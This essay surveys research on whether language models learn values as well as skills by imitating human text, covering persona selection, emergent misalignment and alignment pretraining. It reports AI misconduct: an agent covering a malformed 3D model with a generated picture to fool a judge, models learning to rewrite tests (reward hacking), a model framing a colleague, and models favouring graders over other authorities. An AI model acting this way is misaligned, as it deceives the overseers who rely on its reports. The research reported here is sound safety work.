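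In another experiment, researchers varied how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong while keeping the point in the task and the format of the record the same. Models did better when the record contained fewer errors. This may be because they were trained to predict text, and a document that already contains several mistakes probably has a careless author who will make more. Similarly, in repeated games where players can cooperate or cheat, models became considerably more cooperative when researchers replaced the record with an equally long one that showed cooperation.

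### The case for learning from experience

An agent that learned from its own results would get examples from the situations it reaches. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this is the only way past the ceiling imposed by human data, since new theorems and technologies are not in any existing text. Human ratings also impose a limit, because raters will not reward a strategy whose value they fail to see. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, an expert can read a cake recipe and predict that the cake will be good, but someone who has eaten the cake can provide a better reward.

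Silver and Sutton also expect imitators to inherit flawed ways of thinking. An AI that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. Without such tests, they argue, an AI becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

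Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more with the help of a proof-checking program, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence that learning from experience works where checking is fast and exact, but weaker evidence that it works in business or hiring. Silver and Sutton list profits, sales and exam results among the many signals an agent could learn from, but plentiful signals can still arrive slowly, even for an AI that sees thousands of hires.

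"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also relies on the premise, stated in 2025, that progress from human data was demonstrably slowing. That premise has held up badly, because OpenAI's pretraining progress has since accelerated.

Sutton made a more basic objection in *Richard Sutton*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. Nothing later in a conversation shows whether the model said the right thing, he said, so "there's no ground truth". Patel replied that the model predicts the next token and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, whereas a model of the world would predict how the world responds to that action.

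This objection applies better to an interviewer's notes than to a repair log, because predicting the words in a repair log means predicting whether the glue held. But the model did not choose the glue and could not try another. After training ends, a surprising result does not change what the model has learned unless developers train it again.

Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. Finding a seal, killing it and preparing the meat safely takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so young hunters copy their elders and perhaps make small changes. Sutton agreed, but saw such imitation as a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

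### What imitation gives reinforcement learning to work with

People sometimes write about how they recovered from a mistake. A programmer may post a fix that failed, explain why, and later post one that worked. Such text can teach a model what to do after an error, which recordings of flawless experts don't show.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether such habits matter. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen and Llama, on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before training, Qwen tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama seldom did.

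Llama caught up after the researchers first trained it on examples of these habits. It did just as well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, but meaningless filler of the same length did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits also closed the gap. The text did not need to contain the right answer as long as it showed how people look for one. Polished writing shows this search less often because authors usually delete their false starts.

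Imitation also has to make success likely enough for a reward to reinforce it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a deliberately simple task in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing one film quotation, beginning "life is like a box of chocolates", and gave no credit for near matches.

| Model | Success before training | Success after training |
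|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of the same dependence. It argues that post-training needs good coverage, meaning that the pretrained model gives enough probability to good responses, and that predicting the next token tends to produce it.

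Partial credit can help a model learn to solve problems it rarely solves at first. On one competition problem, Clay and colleagues raised a model's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2% by rewarding only the right answer, and to 92.2% by also rewarding each correct step. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behavior that the original model almost never shows. But the model sometimes solved this problem before the training. When they first trained a version to avoid the answer, partial credit helped it relearn some of the steps, but it never reached the answer. They could also reward the steps accurately because they knew the solution, which nobody does for a ten-year business strategy.

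A model may need only a modest amount of imitation before reinforcement learning works, if the text covers the right subject. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some runs failed. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text increased the gains from reinforcement learning more than making the model four times as large did. Reinforcement learning also raised the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model's usual answers reliable.

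Sutton rejects imitation as a starting point. He told Patel that imitation isn't bad in principle, but that researchers who build on human knowledge have always become attached to that approach and lost to those who relied on experience. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, still considers imitation complementary to reinforcement learning, and compares pretraining data to fossil fuels. The experiments support Patel about current language models, and AlphaProof started from human proofs. They do not rule out a future system that learns without imitating humans first.

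### Projects that only people can judge

Much paid work has no answer that a program can check. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's.

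When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Success rates were no lower on projects that took professionals longer, though one would expect them to be if errors simply accumulated with length. But human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

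Agents did better when a second agent inspected their work and sent it back for revision. As in DAgger, the learner got feedback on its own mistakes, but here the critic was also a language model.

Training on such projects would require a reward for every attempt. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model of a redesigned bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice the deception. If it didn't, an agent trained on its approval would learn to make better pictures. People could not replace the automated judge, because they could not inspect anything like the hundred million attempts that AlphaProof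 learned from.

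## Whether imitation fixes values as it fixes competence

An agent that submits a malformed 3D model along with an attractive picture to cover for it lacks honesty as well as skill. Human writing contains both, so a model that got its skills by imitating people might get decent values in the same way. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

- People's dispositions, such as honesty or spite, shape what they write.
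- A model that can reproduce the writing can also reproduce the dispositions.
- Post-training selects a decent set of dispositions from the many that the model can reproduce.
- Those dispositions stay in place when the model's abilities and circumstances change.

If every step of the argument holds, imitation greatly narrows the range of goals that Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible. There is much better evidence about what models can reproduce than about what they will keep.

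### Characters in human writing

People's dispositions clearly shape what they write, so predicting the next line of a quarrel well requires some grasp of what each person wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model continued a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. To write this, the model needed some representation of both characters' aims, including David's selfish ones.

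Writing is a skewed record of how people tend to behave, and at first there was almost no record of how AI assistants behave. Fiction had plenty of AI characters, but many were murderous, like HAL 9000. The essay *the void* (2025) argues that developers asked models to play a character nobody had properly described, and that what people later wrote about the models supplied the missing details.

These stories can affect a model's answers. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this answer. A model's dispositions may therefore come partly from fiction as well as from how people behave.

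### The persona selection model

A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model has learned to simulate from text. According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, so its traits largely determine how the AI system behaves. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and aim to name it and collect the evidence for it.

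The theory predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In one experiment, a model trained on archaic names for birds later stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. A writer who used those names would probably have lived then. The same reasoning would explain why training on insecure code can make a model express a wish to harm people.

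Some of the behavioral evidence comes from models talking as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to do any of this, and it could easily come from human writing. But a model could pick up the phrase "our bodies" without picking up anyone's values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's expressions of panic while playing Pokémon are stronger evidence, because its reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time, as a panicking person's might.

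Researchers have also studied networks' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which break it down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Features found in a base model usually work in the finished model too, which suggests that post-training leaves most of the model's concepts unchanged. Some features respond strongly to passages in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers artificially activated one of these features, the Assistant showed the corresponding trait.

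Another group found a direction in the network's activity that tracks how far the model is acting as an AI assistant. The base model already has this direction, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. This is better evidence than the blazer because it connects how the model represents a trait in other people with how it shows that trait itself. Marks and colleagues caution that features which survive from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers would overlook features that post-training created from scratch.

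Some model behavior does not seem to fit any character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor performing badly under contradictory stage directions. In their view, the network was portraying an assistant who is knowledgeable but also tends to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. They may be right, but almost any inhuman behavior could be explained this way, so such cases do little to test the theory.

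### Playing a character and being one

Yudkowsky and Soares object that predicting a character is different from being one. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare Tycho Brahe with an AI predicting his journal. Brahe only had to look at the sky to record where Mars was, but the AI would have to calculate the planet's position, so the two could write the same entries by very different means. In *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, they add that training reinforces whatever patterns of thought work, and that no theory limits these to human ones. They are writing about skills such as engineering, but the same might be true of the patterns that produce honest or generous writing.

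A character in the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* states the objection more briefly: being able to predict the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. The other character asks why this would not also imply that predicting the answers to problems in modular arithmetic isn't doing modular arithmetic. (This is arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.)

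Values resemble both examples. Drunkenness involves alcohol in the blood, which a predictor of drunken talk does not need, and honesty may involve feelings that a language model lacks. But people who let a model manage their money mainly need it to handle the money honestly. If the model writes what an honest bookkeeper would write, and software carries out its instructions, the money goes where an honest bookkeeper would send it. The objection matters in practice if the network has some other reason for imitating the bookkeeper and might stop, or if its inhuman way of predicting the bookkeeper fails in an unfamiliar situation.

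Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything beyond the persona has aims, and describe a range of views:

- The shoggoth view takes its name from a tentacled monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. The network has alien goals of its own, plays the Assistant because this serves them, and could drop the mask.
- On the operating system view, the network is like a simulation with the Assistant inside it. It has no more aims than the laws of physics do, and all the goal-directed behavior comes from the characters.
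- On the router view, post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters, and this mechanism can serve a goal that none of the characters has.

On the router view, a system could deceive people even if every character it simulates is honest. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate one person who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020. It could learn to answer most questions as the first person and questions about the Olympics as the second, who truthfully says that they don't know. Checking whether the person speaking is honest would not reveal the deception.

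Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. This is evidence against the view that the network pursues goals of its own in every context.

In another test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks it gets. The model prefers the heads task, working out a probability with dice, to the tails task, writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also favored the outcome that led to its preferred task across 50 versions of the test, which varied the tasks and sometimes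 assigned the preferred one to tails. The base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

So a finished model is no longer a pure predictor, since a pure predictor would give heads and tails equal odds. The network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits may leak into whatever the network writes. In either case, the preference that appeared was the Assistant's, not an alien one, which is mildly reassuring. However, a network hiding an alien goal would have no reason to reveal it in a coin flip.

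Training can produce goal-directed behavior without any persona. Networks that started from random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues think a language model is more likely to reuse the characters it already has, because that is a simpler way to do well in post-training. They expect this to become less certain as post-training grows. In their experience, however, their theory predicted behavior at least as well in 2025 as before, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

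### A man in a queue

Byrnes attributes the decency of current language models to how they learn. A kind act in human text is seldom the first step of a plot, because most people care at least somewhat about others and about fitting in. Pretraining makes the model write as people do, so its kindness also tends to last when the situation changes. Byrnes therefore thinks that users who see a model being nice can draw roughly the same conclusion they would draw about a person.

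On this account, preference tuning owes much of its success to the human text that the base model imitates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a base model's behavior is reliably kind, 2% is kind only until the model could gain from betrayal, and 38% is rude or incoherent. Raters can recognize the rude and incoherent answers, and training on their ratings might remove all of them. But raters cannot tell reliable kindness from temporary kindness, which looks the same until the model has something to gain. Reliable kindness would rise to about 97% and temporary kindness to about 3%, still a ratio of 30 to 1. Byrnes's point is that this favorable ratio comes from human writing, not from the raters. He suspects that RLVR makes the ratio worse, because it rewards success by any means.

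An agent that learned by reward alone would not start with a favorable ratio. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream after a few minutes, with nobody minding. An observer with no social instincts learns that people can stand in the queue and that doing so leads to ice cream, but will join only if they already want ice cream. They may also learn what Ahmed wants and feels, but only as another fact about the world that they can use for or against him, much as hunters think about what their prey wants.

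Most people react differently. They may feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or decide that the queue is for losers, and either reaction slightly changes what they want to do. Byrnes thinks these reactions come so naturally that people forget they need a cause. Humans have innate drives that make kindness and fitting in rewarding, so people can learn by reward and still care about one another. An AI would need something similar in its reward function, the program that assigns its rewards. Byrnes works on this problem and considers it unsolved.

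Byrnes argues that good conduct in training would prove little about an agent without social drives. If cooperating paid off for such an agent in 95% of situations, he thinks it would learn to tell those situations from the other 5%, rather than cooperate in all of them out of habit.

This account convincingly explains why learning about people's values is not enough to make a system share them. Its relevance depends on how future AI will learn. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI that does not imitate text at all, and nobody can yet test that forecast. Today's systems combine imitation with reward, so they fall between the queue example and a base model.

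### Growing past the examples

A decent persona might also fail to last because it becomes more capable than any character in the text. Bostock (2026), in *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument and raises this problem. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.)

Bostock imagines a robot, controlled by Claude, that wants to make coffee when a baby is in its way. A friendly persona will not think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea after considering the result. Human writing covers such cases well. But a superintelligence would have options involving concepts that no writer has thought of. Bostock asks what a virtuous character of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", using nonsense words because no real ones exist. The network would have to extrapolate, and training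 it on huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems is not how people would choose to develop their own values. Bostock concludes that the resulting values would differ from those people would reach by learning and reflecting.

One commenter replied that people who set out to become superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the comparison depends on how they planned to do it. Another expected the motives that post-training strengthens to persist, because developers alternate between training a model's character and its abilities, so the model never has to guess how a superintelligence would behave. This commenter worried more about a persona that secretly resents its work and stops hiding this once it believes it is powerful enough.

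Motives can persist without determining what the persona does when it faces new choices. An employee may remain just as loyal to a company after it splits in two, but loyalty alone will not determine which half they join. Bostock could therefore be right about unfamiliar choices even if the commenter is right that training would not replace the persona's motives.

Later models may also have better examples, because, as Marks and colleagues observe, text about earlier AI systems becomes part of their training data. If each generation behaved well, the next would have somewhat more capable characters to imitate, though still none more capable than itself. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why today's mostly helpful models should not give people hope. Soares answered by citing human evolution, the precedent that Byrnes considers loose.

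### What text settles and what it leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, which means bringing about some outcomes instead of others. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, support the division with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that does not waste opportunities behaves as if it chose the action *a* with the highest value of

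Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) *u*(*o*)

where *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability it gives to outcome *o* if it does *a*, and *u*(*o*) is how much it values that outcome. Observations can correct *p* but not *u*. Hence their slogan: "Accuracy converges; steering does not."

A model that imitates human text also learns to predict people's values. If one person likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and another has the opposite tastes, any good predictor will learn both facts. Different models should therefore converge on what people value, just as they converge on other facts that show up in text. But this knowledge doesn't determine a model's own values, just as knowing both people's tastes perfectly doesn't determine which pizza to order.

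The question is whether imitating human text settles a model's beliefs more than its values. At first sight, both are learned the same way, because a base model matches how often people write something, whether it is a claim about glue or an act in a story. If the finder returns the wallet in 70% of stories about lost wallets, the finder in the model's stories will return it about 70% of the time.

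A single fact about a glue helps a model predict many different documents, such as repair logs. To predict stories about lost wallets, the model needs facts about the characters and the writer. A parable and a thief's memoir call for different endings, and a model that predicts both well has learned how saints and thieves behave. Learning this does not make the model a saint or a thief. Even if there is a correct answer to how people should treat a lost wallet, a system could know that answer and still keep the money.

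Human text gives a model a detailed picture of human values but does not determine which of them it will act on. Still, this leaves fewer possibilities than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument allows, because the characters a model can learn from text mostly have recognizable motives, and decent ones are common. Selecting a decent character is easier for a developer than specifying human values from scratch, provided that the selection works and the character really does produce the model's behavior.

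### Competence has to be selected too

A good reply to this contrast is that text is full of foolish people as well as malicious ones, and a base model imitates both. If developers can get a model to write like a competent physician instead of an incompetent one, perhaps the same methods can get it to act like a kind person instead of a cruel one.

The reply is right that imitation alone does not fix which level of skill a model displays. But Cunningham points out that people tend to write about what they know, so a model that gives the typical answer will discuss water like a hydrologist. The topic therefore leads the model to imitate a competent writer without any effort by the developer, though not necessarily a kind one, since people who write knowledgeably about divorce law may be fair or vindictive.

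Averaging helps with both competence and values, up to a point. If most people who write about lost wallets favor returning them, the output of a model sampled at a low temperature will nearly always favor it too. The result is the ordinary decency of the people who wrote the text, along with any vices they shared.

Characters with opposite aims also need many of the same skills. A fraudster and a fraud investigator both have to understand how accounts work, so a model can learn accounting from either. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly concede that good steering strategies may be objective even though destinations are not, just as an instructor can teach people to drive wherever they want to go. A developer who selects the wrong character may therefore get an equally skilled model, and a test of skill will not reveal the mistake. For example, a competent villain can write a program that passes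 all the tests an incompetent character's program would fail.

Human writing links skill and decency to some extent. Under the persona selection model, deliberately writing insecure code is evidence that the writer isn't both competent and ethical, so selecting for careful work might also select for some goodwill. How much depends on how often skilled people in the text are also good, and many skilled characters in fiction are villains.

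The difference between competence and values is clearest where tests are available, and it shrinks in low-feedback domains. For example, no test shows within a reasonable time which of two recruiter personas judges applicants better. To choose between a shrewd recruiter and a merely confident one, a developer would have to ask raters which answers they preferred. The developer would have little more than that to go on when choosing between an honest recruiter and a plausible liar.

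## What later training does to imitated values

A developer who manages to select the honest recruiter will still keep training the model, perhaps to improve its coding or teach it this year's employment law. Imitation anchors the model's values only if the honesty survives that training. Researchers have tested this by changing one stage of training at a time and measuring the model's conduct as well as its skill.

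### Opinions that shift early

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the opinions of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The drift in a stance is

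*M* = *v*(end) − *v*(start)

where *v* is the average probability of that stance over all the answers on a topic.

Supervised fine-tuning changed opinions most, often very early. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to their peak within the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task examples, became more supportive of immigration (by 0.15), while its neutral answers hardly changed. These shifts matched the training data, since 72.3% of the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither collection was assembled to teach opinions. The models did no worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only those tests would have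 missed the change.

Preference tuning on two popular datasets usually changed opinions much less, although one algorithm raised support on climate change by 0.27. Opinions seem to have changed little mainly because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers favored immigration, an algorithm that trains directly on the pairs raised the model's support for it by 0.53. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a penalty for straying from the starting model produced almost no change, but weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

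Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in its own Gemini models, where most safety-related traits seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The team does not claim that this holds for other companies' models. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind reports that deleting the fine-tuning examples that display a bad trait often does surprisingly little to remove it.

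### Bad answers on one subject

Later training can also change behavior that the training examples don't cover. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

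*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. Models trained on correct answers to similar requests showed no such change, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. A dataset with 25% incorrect answers was enough to cause some misalignment for health advice, while code required 75%.

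Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and it sometimes described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". A reward is only a number, so the model had no malicious text to copy. Wang and colleagues infer that the broad misbehavior was already easy for the model to produce.

Models differ greatly in how far they move. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaved in a fraction *r* of its answers before training and *r*′ after it, its score was

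Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise from 50% to 75%, for example, would score 0.5, because the model moved half the remaining way to misbehaving every time. The table gives averages for five of the models, along with the change in their scores on three capability tests.

| Model | Increase in misbehavior (Δ) | Change in capability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
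| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero. Ministral's result may partly reflect lost competence, since a weaker model makes more mistakes that a judge could take for deception. Lost competence can hardly explain the results for Llama and Qwen3 8B, whose capability barely changed. The two newest models changed least. Gemma 4 became considerably more deceptive (0.425) but otherwise changed little. Qwen3.8 hardly changed at all, possibly because the fine-tuning method adjusts fewer parts of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might rank the models somewhat differently.

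### Why the damage spreads

One explanation is that the training examples select a different character. Wang and colleagues looked for features in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after training on bad answers. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment is active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Activating it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several other features with strong effects respond to sarcasm.

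Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates persona features in open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions representing character traits appear early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. These findings fit the persona selection model well. A network trained to imitate human text learns to imitate villains as well as helpful assistants, and later training on a few thousand bad answers can be enough to make it act like a villain.

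*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away earlier safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning, though, models with safety training shifted less toward misalignment than models without it, so safety training does seem to give some protection.

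The harm may also depend on whether the model believes what it learns to write. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general capability. The trained model wrote wrong answers when it answered freely, but in multiple-choice tests it still gave the right ones a higher probability.

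In one experiment, researchers taught a model false versions of 12 recent news events, one at a time. Some training data had the model assert the false version without believing it, and other data described a world in which it was true. The second kind caused less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 events. With the first kind, the more the model's internal activity still favored the true version, the more misaligned the model became (a correlation of 0.96). Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of the data.

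A person who keeps asserting what they think is false is lying, and liars in human writing tend to have other faults. This interpretation would connect the result with the villains, but it is only an interpretation. Evidence also conflicts on how the obviousness of wrong advice affects misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Some of the difference may be because they did not count absurd answers as misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those answers.

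### Changing what models read about AI

If models learn characters by imitation, developers could try to give them better ones to imitate. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

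Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Text about AI | Situations in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
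|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. All four models then went through the same post-training, without reinforcement learning. When prompted to behave well after this training, the model that had read the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra bad examples also ended up better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behavior clearly may be easier to train out of it. The good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

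In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) put the desired character into the training text by inserting short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents. Another model wrote the comments according to a list of principles. The researchers trained some models on these comments throughout pretraining, and others only near the end.

Models with 3 billion parameters chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often when they were trained on the comments from the start than when they were trained on them late. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that the trial behind a life-saving drug used fabricated results. The gap was only about 4 points in smaller models with less training, so the benefit of starting early may grow with scale. The benefit mostly disappeared when the post-training conversations did not match the character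 in the comments.

Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding their documents late in training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, models given the documents late chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout. The documents described what an AI should do in situations much like the test, which a model may be able to learn quickly. Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to work out what the same principles imply for an AI in a dilemma.

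Minder and colleagues also trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models then scored lower on the tests of values, although those that had read the comments from the start still scored higher than the rest. Resistance to harmful requests fell more. On one test, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training largely prevented both declines.

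Both studies used small models that chose between written options, so it is uncertain how the models would act as agents. Neither study tested whether the benefits would last through the heavy reinforcement learning that leading models now undergo.

### Rewards for cheating

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat even when nobody has given it an example of cheating. A coding model gets its reward when the tests pass, and altering the tests may be easier than writing a correct program. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned such reward hacking in its training environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this result with four open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

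The models trained on programming problems with three known ways to cheat. In one version, the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most runs. Their behavior outside these problems changed much less consistently. The worst models in this version reached only about 6% on a combined score from several tests of misalignment.

In another version, the models learned about the tricks from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. One small model then framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test. However, its combined score was only 12.8%, and some of that misbehavior also appeared in a comparison model that had no chance to cheat. For two of the four models, reading the documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began. Reading about cheating may therefore affect what a model learns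 when it cheats.

Wang and colleagues found that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

Cheating may teach a model to care about the score more than it teaches malice. OpenAI tested this on versions of its o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Researchers trained two copies of each version on synthetic documents. In one set of documents, the grader liked a certain coding style and another authority disliked it, and in the other set their preferences were reversed. The measure was

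grader gap = (how often the first copy used the style) − (how often the second copy used it)

If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favor. The gap grew over the run, so the model increasingly sided with the grader. In separate work on o3 and newer models, OpenAI found that the models also reasoned more about how a task is scored or overseen as this kind of training went on. These results support Byrnes's suspicion that rewarding success however it is achieved weakens the values learned by imitation, though trying to please a grader is still far from betraying people.

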